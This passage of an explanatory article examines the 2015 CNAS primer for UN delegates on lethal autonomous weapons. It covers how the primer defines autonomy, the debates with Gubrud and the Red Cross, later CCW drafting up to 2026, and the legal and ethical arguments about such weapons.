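# "Autonomous Weapons at the UN: A Primer for Delegates" (CNAS, 2015)

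## The briefing and the meeting it was written for

*Autonomous Weapons at the UN: A Primer for Delegates* is a four-page briefing on weapons that, once someone activates them, find and attack targets without a person choosing each one. The delegates were diplomats about to discuss such weapons at a United Nations meeting in Geneva from 13 to 17 April 2015. Paul Scharre, Michael Horowitz and Kelley Sayler wrote the primer for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank in Washington, which put it on its website on 7 April.

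Diplomats call these weapons lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. Much of the debate about them turns on where the human stands in relation to a "loop", meaning the cycle of picking a target and attacking it. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a longer CNAS study that came out that February (the February paper from here on), sort weapons this way:

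- With a human **in the loop**, a person decides which specific targets the weapon will attack. A pilot who picks out an enemy aircraft and fires a homing missile at it is in the loop, even though the missile steers itself.
- With a human **on the loop**, the weapon picks and attacks targets itself while a person watches and can stop it. Ship defences that shoot down incoming missiles can work like this.
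- With a human **out of the loop**, the weapon picks its own targets and nobody can step in. The paper's main example is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that flies a search pattern until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it.

### A treaty that runs on consensus

The Geneva talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that entered into force in 1983. According to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, an explainer from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the treaty exists to ban or restrict particular weapons that cause unjustifiable suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. The main text mostly contains rules on joining and adding to the treaty. The prohibitions are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and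 explosives left behind after a war.

Any member state may propose a new protocol. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers comes up often in arguments about autonomous weapons because states banned those lasers before anyone had used them.

Every party to the treaty has to agree to add a new protocol, which then binds only the states that ratify it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance* (2017). The treaty also has no way to verify or enforce compliance.

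Consensus here means the absence of formal objection, as Ebo and Prizeman (2026) explain in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*. A state can dislike parts of a text and still let it pass, but one state's objection can stop the decision, which is why some governments complain of a de facto veto. States can also use it to block much smaller steps than a treaty. In 2021, Russia and Cuba blocked Ireland's proposal for informal consultations on the incendiary weapons protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021).

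Governments that lose patience with the CCW can negotiate a treaty outside it. They did so for anti-personnel mines in the 1990s and again for cluster munitions, when Norway led a group of states into separate negotiations in 2007 and had a treaty by May 2008. But the states with the most weapons may stay away. China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States all refused to join the separate mine ban, whereas the CCW's weaker protocol on mines binds all six, as the Arms Control Association notes. So the CCW's consensus rule tends to produce either nothing or modest rules that major military powers will accept, and it isn't obvious in advance whether either outcome is better than a strong treaty without those powers.

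### How the talks reached April 2015

The CCW took up autonomous weapons after several years of outside pressure. A UN human rights investigator had raised the subject in a 2010 report, but governments barely responded. Just Security's *Major New Step Forward For International Debate on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2013) credits scientists, UN investigators and civil society groups with changing that, through a major report by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic in 2012, a second UN report in 2013 and the launch that year of an international campaign for a ban. France took up the cause among governments. In November 2013 the CCW's 117 member states agreed to hold a four-day informal meeting of experts in May 2014.

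That first meeting drew 87 countries and settled very little. *Humanitarian arms control*, Boulanin and Grip's survey of the year's diplomacy for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, records disagreement over whether to define the weapons. France and the United States thought it too early, while Austria and Germany wanted a more substantive definition. Austria proposed freezing development and testing. Spain called the idea premature without an agreed scope, France objected that a freeze would hamper civilian research on the same technology, and Israel and the United States did not comment. The provisional agenda of the CCW (2014) lists Scharre as a speaker on the first afternoon, on whether existing weapons showed a trend towards more autonomy.

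In November 2014 the member states had to decide whether to continue the talks. About twenty speakers addressed the subject and the great majority wanted to continue, according to *Discussions on deadly weapons*, a report by the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will. Russia doubted that continuing was wise but did not formally object, so the consensus rule allowed the talks to go on.

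The states approved only an informal meeting of up to five days "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area, according to the mandate reproduced by UNODA. The chair, Ambassador Michael Biontino of Germany, would then write a report under his own responsibility. The delegates therefore had no treaty text to negotiate and no power to adopt one. They also could not issue joint recommendations, which member states did allow the 2016 meeting to do.

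"Autonomous Weapons at the UN" is a short explainer meant to give delegates terms to use in that week's discussions and to suggest what they should talk about next.

### The authors and their project

Scharre's interest in the subject began in 2007, according to a profile in TIME, when his Army Ranger unit in Iraq came across a roadside bomb and he watched a small robot, rather than a technician in a heavy suit, defuse it. He later worked at the Pentagon, where he led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the US military's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. CNAS mentions this role at the start of *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), his commentary on a later version of the directive. He left for CNAS in 2013. Horowitz was a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania with a part-time post at CNAS, and he later directed an office for emerging capabilities at the Pentagon. Sayler was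 a research associate at CNAS.

The author lines on the primer's last page give only the CNAS and university posts, so a delegate who read nothing else would not have learned that one of the three authors had led the drafting of American policy on autonomous weapons. This is useful to know when reading the definitions, which stay close to the Pentagon's, though it doesn't make any of the answers wrong.

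The primer was part of a larger project called Ethical Autonomy, which CNAS (2014) announced on 28 October 2014 with Scharre, Horowitz and their colleague Ben FitzGerald as directors. The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, paid for it. CNAS presented the project as help for states, activists, academics and militaries who were struggling with a hard subject. The foundation was a little more direct on its grant page, saying it expected the work to "inform and shape the debate on autonomous weapons". The considerations CNAS wanted to balance included ethics, strategic stability and "future warfighting needs". The last is an ordinary concern for a defence think tank, but the groups campaigning for a ban would not have listed it.

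### What is on the four pages

The primer consists of nine questions with short answers, mostly in bullet points, along with two boxes and a recommendation.

| Page | Question | Answer in brief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What are LAWS? | Weapons meant to select and engage targets on their own after activation. Today's drones differ, because a person is responsible for firing. |
| 1 | Why discuss them? | Computer technology is advancing fast, and simple forms already exist, mostly under human supervision. |
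| 1–2 | What issues should delegates consider? | What is technically possible, who is accountable under the law of war, and how the weapons might affect a crisis between states. |
| 2 | Do they exist today? | Most highly automated weapons do not count. Over 30 countries operate human-supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles. |
| 2 | Are they illegal? | No specific rule prohibits them. Some uses might be illegal and others lawful. |
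| 3 | Do they violate human dignity? | The law of war gives combatants no right to a dignified death, and neither does custom. |
| 3 | Are they immoral or unethical? | They might reduce civilian deaths and war crimes. They might also weaken moral responsibility and lead to more killing. |
| 3 | Are they unpredictable? | They follow their programming every time, which helps in familiar conditions and may fail in new ones. |
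| 4 | Are they stabilising or destabilising? | Possibly either. They could cause accidental escalation, but automated missile defences could reduce the incentive to attack. |

The answer on legality names two principles of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in war. Distinction requires an attacker to tell civilians from combatants. Proportionality forbids attacks in which the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), the project's second long study (the March paper), adds the other main principles: military necessity, a rule against weapons calculated to cause unnecessary suffering to combatants, and a duty to take precautions to limit civilian casualties. All of these apply to any weapon, autonomous or not.

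Each box condenses one of the two long papers. The box on page two defines autonomous, human-supervised and semi-autonomous weapons, almost word for word from the February paper. The box on page three lists three components of "meaningful human control" from the March paper. The phrase had become a major theme at the 2014 meeting, where several states wanted to require such control over decisions to use force, though nobody had agreed on what it meant.

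Scharre and colleagues then advise states to use the week to understand the weapons better, and afterwards to examine "strategic stability issues" more closely, perhaps in a working group. By stability they mean, roughly, whether such weapons would make rival states more likely to strike first or to stumble into a war that neither wanted. The primer's own emphasis matches this advice, with about two hundred words in the answer on stability and about fifty in the one on legality.

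Their reason is that the discussions so far had dealt largely with how the weapons would behave in war and with humanitarian concerns. This seems fair, if slightly overstated. The 2014 agenda did include a question on international security and stability, and Boulanin and Grip report that Austria and Germany warned at that meeting about proliferation and a greater risk of war. But delegates had one afternoon for that question and every other military topic, while international law had two sessions of its own.

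### The earlier brief

The primer was the second brief of its kind by Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler. Five months earlier, they had written the two-page *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations* (2014) for the meeting that would decide whether the talks continued. They asked states to renew the mandate and to spend the next round on technical questions and clearer terminology.

States did renew it, but there is little reason to credit the brief. Most of the governments that spoke already favoured more talks, and the brief came out only in the week of the decision.

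The primer reuses a good deal of the November brief, including the line about intelligent humanoid robots remaining science fiction and the passage on how autonomous weapons could affect a crisis. The November brief said that LAWS "generally do not exist today", but the April primer replaced that with an answer on the systems that over 30 countries already operated. The brief called for the talks to continue, while the primer called for steering them towards stability. The brief also attributes the idea of meaningful human control to "activists", whereas the primer says "some have suggested" it.

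### The missing proposal for a ban

The primer drops the activists and their main demand. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of 54 non-governmental organisations by the February paper's count, wanted a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. It had a sizeable presence in Geneva. Its own briefing for the week, *2015 CCW meeting on killer robots*, announced a delegation of 45 people and a lunchtime event on the opening Monday at which the Nobel peace laureate Jody Williams would argue that a ban should be central to the talks. The campaign also warned against a long process with a weak result or none, and wanted a more ambitious mandate.

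Scharre and Horowitz had published their view on a ban two months earlier. In the February paper, they praise activists for raising awareness but argue that calling for a legally binding ban before understanding the weapons is "putting the cart before the horse". The primer includes neither the proposed ban nor their objection to it.

The primer may have left out the most divisive question, whether to ban autonomous weapons, so that delegations on every side would read it, though nothing the authors published at the time confirms this. The April meeting's lack of power to ban anything is a less likely reason, because the meeting had no power to set up a working group on strategic stability either, and the primer recommended one anyway. A ban was also due to be discussed. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' account of the programme, delegates would spend Friday morning looking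 for common ground on a ban, restrictions, regulations or a code of conduct.

The gap is most noticeable in the answer on legality. It correctly says that no specific rule of IHL prohibited autonomous weapons, but it does not mention that states could write one, or that they had done so for blinding lasers twenty years earlier, under the treaty that had brought the delegates to Geneva.

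## How the primer separates autonomous weapons from other weapons

A ban on autonomous weapons, or any milder rule, would need some way to tell which weapons it covers. Scharre and colleagues offer one in the box on the primer's second page, which defines three kinds of weapon:

- An autonomous weapon system is one that, once someone activates it, "is intended to select and engage targets" that no human has specifically decided to attack.
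- A human-supervised autonomous weapon system does the same, but people can monitor it and "intervene to halt its operation, if necessary".
- A semi-autonomous weapon automates one or more targeting functions, but its users intend it to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human has decided on.

The test is whether a human has decided to attack the specific targets. A weapon is autonomous if no one has made that decision and semi-autonomous if someone has, however much of the remaining work it does by itself. An autonomous weapon that a person can stop is called a supervised autonomous weapon, but it still counts as autonomous.

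By the primer's own definition, autonomous weapons already existed in large numbers in 2015, though its answer on whether they exist mentions them only in a bullet point beginning "However".

### Three things people mean by "autonomy"

The definitions come from the February paper, which its authors wrote partly because people kept talking past one another. After the first UN meeting in May 2014, Scharre, in *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*, described a serious discussion with "a strong sense of confusion" about its subject. His diagnosis, which Scharre and Horowitz repeat, is that "autonomy" can refer to three different things:

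- The relationship between human and machine, meaning whether a person is in, on or out of the loop.
- The complexity of the machine. People tend to call a tripwire automatic, a self-driving car automated and a robot that taught itself to walk autonomous, though they disagree about where one word should give way to the next.
- The task. A driverless car steers itself, but its passenger still chooses the destination.

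A machine's complexity, the degree of human control over it, and the task it performs can vary independently. A land mine and a toaster both work by simple switches and run without human involvement once they are on, but the mine is more dangerous because of its task. Scharre and Horowitz conclude that it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without specifying the task.

An attack involves many tasks, such as finding and tracking possible targets, ranking them, aiming, timing the shot and steering the munition. Machines had already been doing some of these tasks for seventy years. *Autonomous Weapons at the UN* classifies weapons only by the human's role in choosing specific targets. The weapon's complexity doesn't matter, so a missile can become far better at recognising ships and dodging defences and still be semi-autonomous, while a crude weapon that picks its own targets is autonomous.

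"Autonomous Weapons at the UN" defends its definition partly by its fit with existing usage. The Pentagon, Human Rights Watch, the Red Cross and the UN investigator Christof Heyns had all used broadly similar language. The primer also starts from the premise that, "whatever they are defined to be, they generally do not exist today", so a definition of autonomous weapons that includes large numbers of existing weapons is almost certainly wrong. If a common weapon turned out to be dangerous for exactly the reasons people fear autonomous ones, someone following this reasoning would reject the definition that included it rather than question the weapon. On the other hand, no major military was likely to negotiate away its homing missiles, so a definition that included them might have ended the discussion.

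### Sorting real weapons

The oldest case in the February paper is the German Wren torpedo of the Second World War. It ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. A submarine crew would find an enemy ship before firing at it, because a torpedo fired into open sea without a known target would be wasted. The Wren counts as semi-autonomous because a human had chosen the target.

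An air-to-air missile fired beyond visual range is a harder case because the pilot never sees the enemy aircraft. A computer identifies possible targets, typically from radar, and the pilot decides using that information along with altitude, speed and electronic friend-or-foe signals. Some missiles are then launched without data on the particular aircraft. They fly to a point in space, switch on their seekers and search for anything that matches. The pilot keeps control through tactics, by firing so that only the intended aircraft should be in the seeker's view when it switches on. Scharre and Horowitz call this semi-autonomous too. That seems right as a description of what pilots try to do, but such a missile has no data to distinguish the intended aircraft from another that matches.

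Aegis, which defends American ships, and Patriot, which defends sites on land, have modes in which a person approves each shot. In their wartime modes, they fire at any incoming threat that fits preset criteria while a person watches, which makes them human-supervised autonomous weapons. The value of this supervision is debatable. Scharre admits that operators may not notice a malfunction until the system has fired at the wrong thing. Heyns thought that people who cannot follow decisions made in nanoseconds are out of the loop in practice. According to the February paper, crews can at least prevent further shots, and they sit close enough to switch the machine off by hand. The paper also says that these systems target only objects, but it counts aircraft as objects, and in 2003 Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft with crews aboard.

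The most useful comparison is between two weapons that home in on enemy radars, the Israeli Harpy and the American High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile (HARM). The flight times below are range divided by speed.

| | Harpy | HARM |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum range | 500 km | 90 km |
| Top speed | 185 km/h | Over 1,200 km/h |
| Time in the air | About 2.7 hours | About 4.5 minutes |
| Who picks the radar | The weapon | The person who fires it |
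| Category | Autonomous, unsupervised | Semi-autonomous |

Whoever fires a HARM has to know where a radar is, because the missile would probably run out of fuel before finding one by chance. A Harpy can stay in the air about 36 times as long, so its crew can send it to an area to search for radars. This difference in use puts the Harpy in a separate category, even though the two weapons' seekers may work in much the same way.

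In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a legal study from the University of Exeter, Sari (2026) sorts the two weapons the same way. But he warns that a homing missile starts to fall into the Harpy's category if users widen its settings so that it can lock on to any member of a class within a search area. Scharre had made a similar point about the sensor fuzed weapon, an American munition that scatters small heat-seeking charges over a group of vehicles. It is semi-autonomous if the pilot has picked out the group, but it selects its own targets if the pilot drops it without first identifying a target group.

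### Thirty countries and two missing weapons

The primer says that "over 30 nations already operate" human-supervised autonomous weapons. The February paper lists exactly 30 countries that "employ or have in development" at least one such system. Only 29 of them had one in service, because South Africa is listed only for the LEDS-150, a vehicle protection system that its maker hoped to introduce in 2015 and was still trying to sell.

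The primer's figure may still have been right. According to the appendix to the February paper, 25 navies have the Phalanx, an automated gun that shoots down missiles close to a ship, but the appendix names only 16 of them. It also mentions a German system bought by an unnamed Asian country, rumoured to be Singapore. The true total could easily have passed 30, but the primer does not show that it did. A newer figure from Sari, that more than twenty states besides the United States have adopted the Phalanx, fits either number.

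The count of countries also depends on what "select" means. In 2018, as Sari recounts, Britain told the UN talks that the Phalanx can detect targets within limits its controller sets, but cannot both detect and select them through its own reasoning. On that view, the Phalanx isn't autonomous, and most of the other weapons in the appendix probably aren't either. The count could then fall from thirty countries to almost none.

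The primer's omission of the Harpy and the PMK-2 is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Scharre and Horowitz call these weapons "isolated exceptions", the only fully autonomous weapons they found in service. The PMK-2 is a sea mine that responds to a passing ship by releasing a torpedo that pursues a target. Russia and China had it, and Israel had sold the Harpy to Turkey, South Korea, India and China. The primer says only that some simple autonomous weapons exist and that they are "generally" supervised, so a delegate could reasonably have concluded that unsupervised ones did not yet exist.

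In February, two of the primer's three authors had written that the most likely near-term autonomous weapons were loitering munitions that search a wide area, rather than humanoid robots. The primer mentions humanoid robots but leaves out loitering munitions, although even in four pages it had room for a sentence on one of them, the Harpy.

### Gubrud's objection

On 12 April, the day before the Geneva meeting opened, the physicist Mark Gubrud challenged the distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Gubrud (2015) was mainly criticising the Pentagon's 2012 directive, whose definitions the primer adapts. The directive says a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets "that have been selected by a human operator", but it does not explain how closely the operator has to specify the target, whether by name, type, location or behaviour.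 A human could also "select" a target before the weapon has started looking for it, and then send the weapon to find it.

His example was the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, due to enter American service in 2018. By his account, it could avoid unexpected threats, search for an enemy fleet, identify the one ship it would attack and plan its final approach without contact with a human. The Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous, which exempted it from the directive's requirement that three senior officials approve a new lethal autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding.

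Scharre and Horowitz had already reworded the definition after exchanges with Gubrud, making it depend on what "a human has decided" to attack. Gubrud thought this clarified very little, and joked that the Terminator might qualify as semi-autonomous if a person gave it orders.

The primer has a partial answer on the missile. Its definition allows for "specific groups of targets", so a crew that has located a fleet and fires at it has made the required decision, even if the missile picks the ship, while a crew that fires towards waters where a fleet might be has not. But an outsider could not tell the two cases apart by examining the missile, and Gubrud feared that the Pentagon would read "selected" more permissively as the technology improved.

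He also objected that the primer avoids the word "decision" for anything a weapon does. An anti-ship missile has to distinguish a cruiser from a cruise liner. Its computers score how well the signals match a database, and the threshold for attack has to be below complete certainty, or the missile would never attack. Leaving out the word avoids an argument about free will, but somebody may still die because of the score.

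Gubrud proposed instead to treat any system that operates without further human intervention as autonomous, an approach he called "autonomy without mystery". This definition would include many homing missiles, and the Wren. The February paper had already answered this in a footnote, which said that if homing counts as selecting, autonomous weapons have existed for nearly three-quarters of a century and the discussion is "a lot of fuss for nothing". Gubrud replied that the concern was about future weapons, and that a treaty could start from a broad definition and then list exceptions, such as missiles that fly to fixed coordinates, or defences against incoming munitions with human supervision and a limited range. He would ban hunting weapons like the anti-ship missile outright, and forbid all autonomous systems from seeking generic classes of target.

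The footnote doesn't defeat this proposal, which would leave old torpedoes alone. A better objection is that governments would argue over the list of exceptions instead, each wanting one for its own missiles. Negotiators would need some principle for granting exceptions. Gubrud's rule against generic classes is close to the primer's test, because when a weapon is sent after a class of targets, nobody has chosen its specific target. The two sides may have been closer than they sounded, since much of their disagreement is over whether a borderline missile is permitted or prohibited by default.

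### "Intended to" or "can"

The primer also changes the Pentagon's wording to remove an overlap between the two categories. In the Pentagon's directive, an autonomous weapon is one that "can" select and engage targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon is one that "is intended to" engage only targets a human has selected. A missile that starts looking for its target in flight could fit both definitions, because it can hit an aircraft nobody chose even though its users intend otherwise. The primer uses "is intended to" in both definitions.

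The case for defining autonomous weapons by intention is that weapons with similar hardware can leave people very different decisions to make, as Scharre argued with his example of heat-seeking charges. The United States (2020) later raised the same difficulty at the UN talks with the example of a missile that recognises tanks, and suggested that delegates consider whether their concern was the type of weapon or how people use it. But intentions are hard to inspect. A government can describe its intentions however it likes and change them without changing the weapon, which is awkward under a treaty with no means of verification. A definition based on what a weapon can do is easier to test, but it includes a great many ordinary homing missiles.

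The primer also defines supervised weapons more loosely than the directive does. The directive requires that operators be able to step in "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The primer requires only that they be able to step in "if necessary", so a system could count as supervised even if its operator could act only after such damage had occurred.

Several of the wordings below look almost interchangeable. Only the 2012 and 2014 ones predate the primer.

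| Source | Date | An autonomous weapon is one that... |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon directive | November 2012 | "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" |
| Red Cross expert meeting | March 2014 | can independently select and attack targets |
| The primer, after the February paper | April 2015 | is intended to select and engage targets no human has specifically chosen |
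| Red Cross statement | 13 April 2015 | selects and attacks targets without human intervention, where selecting includes searching, detecting, identifying and tracking |
| Pentagon directive, updated | January 2023 | "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" |
| CCW draft | June 2026 | can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operating it |

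Scharre and Horowitz thought their definition essentially matched the Red Cross's. But six days after the primer came out, the Red Cross told the Geneva meeting that "selecting" included searching for a target, detecting it and tracking it. Homing missiles do much of this, so a literal reading would put the Red Cross's position closer to Gubrud's. The disagreement has lasted, and Sari finds no accepted account of what selecting a target involves and at least five meanings of "identify" in the UN talks.

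The American definition has barely changed. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, the directive was last updated in January 2023, and its definitions depend on the operator's role, not on technical sophistication. The directive now uses "operator" instead of "human operator", but this matters less than it may seem because it defines an operator as a person.

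The CCW draft changed more. Sari traces two additions about the human role in choosing targets. Under the first, from December 2025, a weapon still counts as autonomous even if people set the parameters of its targets. The second, from March 2026, is an exception. In its June wording, a weapon does not count when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". By September the draft used "is capable of" instead of "can" and required the group to be "specific" too.

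Before the text was adopted, the chair said he understood the definition to depend on what a weapon can do, not on its design purpose or primary function, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The group had considered proposals based on purpose but had not adopted them. He explained that a specific group of targets could be a particular formation the attackers had identified, but not a class of targets within which the weapon chooses. The chair later told a United Nations preparatory meeting that states had adopted the group's report by consensus on 4 September.

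The CCW text rejects the primer's "intended to" but makes much the same distinction between a specific target and a class of targets. It covers the Harpy but not a homing missile fired at a formation its crew has found. The exception depends on what the people using the weapon determined before a particular attack, so the same missile might be covered in one attack and exempt in another. In August, the ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, had called the draft's definition workable and urged states not to narrow it.

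### Weapons in use now

News reports rarely give enough detail to apply any of these tests. In March 2026 ThePrint referred to "AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons" in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. An AFP report in The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), said that countries were already using weapons that could select and attack targets by themselves. Both descriptions could fit the same drone, and its wreckage might look identical however it had been used. In the primer's sense, the drone is semi-autonomous if its operator marks a particular vehicle on a video feed and software steers the last stretch, but autonomous if the operator sends it to search a district for anything that looks like a tank.

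The most frequently cited case is the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition. A UN panel reported its use against retreating forces in Libya in March 2020 and described it as having a true "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari points out that, even taken at face value, the account doesn't show that the weapon carried out the whole process of choosing a target, including the checks that military staff normally make. The primer's test is less demanding, since it requires only that nobody had chosen those particular forces. The panel's phrase suggests that the Kargu-2 could have found targets by itself, but it doesn't show what its operators had decided before launch.

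## The primer's answers on law, ethics and human control

No treaty singles out autonomous weapons, so Scharre and colleagues treat their legality as a question of how people use them, as lawyers do with most weapons, including rifles. A weapon that targets submarines in the open ocean may never come near a civilian, but one that targets trucks in a city could violate the rule of distinction on its first attack.

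IHL also prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can aim them at a military target or limit their effects. The primer doesn't mention that an autonomous weapon of this kind would be illegal however it was used. The omission is small, since few people think all autonomous weapons are like this. Even the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues for a ban in *Robots and respect* (2016), accepts that they are not inherently indiscriminate, because some could work reliably against ships, tanks or aircraft in a limited area.

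### The Red Cross and the Martens Clause

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) worries most about autonomous weapons that attack people. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. The victims might be civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, whom international humanitarian law also protects.

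The ICRC therefore wants to ban autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. It would limit the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. To show the danger of attacking other objects, it gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while, then returns to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has also called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, as Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*.

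The ICRC says these proposals for new law go beyond existing IHL. It is mainly arguing that existing law is not enough, rather than contradicting the primer's answer.

The primer leaves out a more direct challenge, the Martens Clause of 1899. The clause requires states to take account of the "laws of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience" in situations that no other international law governs. Human Rights Watch appealed to it in its 2012 report on killer robots. Delegates discussed it at the first UN meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014, according to *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW*, an account by the British campaign group Article 36.

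Article 36 argued at that meeting that the principles of humanity behind IHL can be read as requiring human moral reasoning about each attack. On this view, weapons that don't allow such reasoning already conflict with the law's foundations, though Article 36 thought a new treaty was needed to make the requirement explicit. Horowitz and Scharre describe a similar argument in the March paper, that the rule was always implicit and didn't need to be written down because nobody could use force without direct human control.

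Lawyers disagree about how much the clause can do. Some think it can make a weapon illegal by itself, and others think it only guides interpretation where the written rules don't cover a case. Evidence about the public conscience is also limited. In a poll of 1,000 Americans that the political scientist Charli Carpenter presented at a side event in 2014, a modest majority of 55 per cent opposed autonomous weapons, and people with military ties opposed them more strongly. Still, the primer could have told delegates in one more sentence that the argument didn't end with the written rules.

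### Dignity and the decision to kill

On dignity, the primer says that neither IHL nor custom gives combatants a "right to a dignified death", and that soldiers have always died in ways that were horrible but legal.

This answer misses the critics' argument. At the 2014 meeting, Christof Heyns and Peter Asaro, a philosopher who studies military robots, argued that taking a human life requires someone to consider the life they are about to take. Asaro added that a machine cannot understand what that life is worth. Their objection is to how the decision is made, so it would still apply if the death were instant and painless, and it applies to civilians as well as soldiers. Because the objection is moral, the absence of a legal right does not refute it.

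The objection may not succeed, but Sparrow gives it a firmer basis by drawing on Thomas Nagel, who argued that even in war we have to treat an enemy as a person and not merely as part of a situation. Killing can be compatible with this if the killer recognises the enemy as someone who is liable to attack. But if a robot chooses the victim, nobody recognises the victim in this way.

As Sparrow recognises, this argument assumes that the robot does the killing. But if the robot is only a tool, the relationship is between the victim and the officer who launched it. That officer may not know who will die, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. Land mines kill whoever steps on them. Anyone who accepts these weapons will struggle to reject autonomous ones for being impersonal, though the comparison may just make people more uneasy about mines.

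The more defenders of autonomous weapons praise a machine's ability to make complex decisions by itself, the harder it is for them to describe it as a mere tool that carries out its commander's intentions.

Sparrow ultimately relies on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses, and what counts as mutilation depends partly on shared attitudes. He thinks most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone treats them like vermin. The corpse example is a problem for the primer because it shows that the law of war protects combatants' dignity in at least one way unrelated to pain.

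Sparrow admits that this makes the case for a ban much weaker than its supporters might like, though he considers it sufficient. The argument's weak point is that the convention condemning autonomous weapons could disappear if people get used to them, as they got used to bombing from the air. Heyns and Asaro's objection doesn't depend on opinion in this way, but it needs an explanation of why the officer's decision to launch isn't enough.

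### Would there be more killing or less?

On ethics, Scharre and colleagues give arguments for and against autonomous weapons without taking a side. Autonomous weapons might be more precise than people and so kill fewer civilians. They might also let people shift moral responsibility onto machines, use force more often and kill more overall.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin is the best-known advocate of the first view. As Sparrow summarises his argument, a robot could take more risks to confirm a target before firing, because it has no life to lose. It could have better sensors and combine information faster, and it wouldn't act out of fear or anger.

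Sparrow thinks Arkin underestimates the difficulty. A weapon would have to tell a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, and then work out whether the person holding the rifle is a fighter, since in some places men carry one as a matter of honour. Children may be climbing on an old tank in a playground. A warship with its guns destroyed may look the same on radar as one that can still fight. In 2016 Sparrow expected such judgements to require human-level general intelligence. AI has improved a lot since then, which weakens this part of his case, but a large model's success at interpreting a street scene doesn't show that a small drone can do so in combat.

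Testing the claim about precision would require comparing civilian deaths from autonomous and human attacks on similar missions. If the autonomous weapons were used at sea and the infantry in a city, the difference in deaths would mostly reflect how many civilians were present.

Even a lower civilian death toll wouldn't convince everyone. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse himself by saying that others typically kill three. Sparrow argues that the same goes for machines, unless only the total number of deaths matters. Someone living in the war zone might still prefer the machine, but Sparrow replies that this isn't meaningful consent, because they are only choosing which of two threats to live under. He seems right about consent, but that doesn't make the lower death toll unimportant.

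Assessing the effects of shifted responsibility requires evidence on the number of attacks as well as the harm from each. If autonomous weapons halved civilian deaths per attack but armies attacked three times as often, total civilian deaths would rise by half. A study that measured only precision would show an improvement and miss this increase.

The primer's other pair of arguments concerns emotion. One is that soldiers sometimes hold their fire when they could lawfully kill, and a machine might not. The other is that soldiers sometimes commit war crimes out of rage, and a machine that followed IHL would not. There is likely to be more evidence of the crimes than of the restraint, because atrocities leave bodies and witnesses and sometimes lead to trials, while a soldier's decision not to shoot usually leaves no record.

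The argument about rage also depends on someone having programmed the weapon to follow IHL, a condition Scharre and colleagues state. A machine that feels no anger also won't refuse a criminal order. The ICRC warns that governments and armed groups could acquire or modify anti-personnel autonomous weapons and make violations worse.

### Following the program

According to the primer, "autonomous systems will follow their programming every time", which makes them more predictable than people in familiar conditions. But they may lack a human's flexibility in conditions their programmers did not foresee.

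The second half of this is a fair warning. The first half is true but less reassuring than it sounds, because a weapon can follow its program and still be unpredictable to its user. Sparrow reserves "autonomous" for weapons complex enough that, even when they work perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what they will attack and why. His clearest case is a weapon whose behaviour comes largely from machine learning. Such a weapon also follows its programming every time, but no programmer wrote the rule it uses to recognise a tank.

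This problem is worse in war than for the self-driving cars and autopilots that the primer mentions, because an enemy has every reason to push a weapon outside the conditions in which it was reliable, while other drivers aren't usually trying to confuse a car. The Pentagon's 2012 directive accordingly asked for tests in realistic environments against "adaptive adversaries", as Horowitz and Scharre note. Those tests, together with error rates in conditions the designers hadn't prepared for, would be the relevant evidence for the primer's claim, although the tests can only include tricks that the testers thought of.

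### Where the three components come from

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper on British policy. Many supporters of a ban hoped to require such control for all weapons, believing that autonomous ones were unlikely to meet the standard. Horowitz and Scharre worried that without a definition the term would be just a pleasant-sounding catchphrase.

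The primer starts with an example of what meaningful human control has to exclude. A person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light comes on, and each press fires a weapon. A human fires the weapon, but knows nothing about the target or the consequences.

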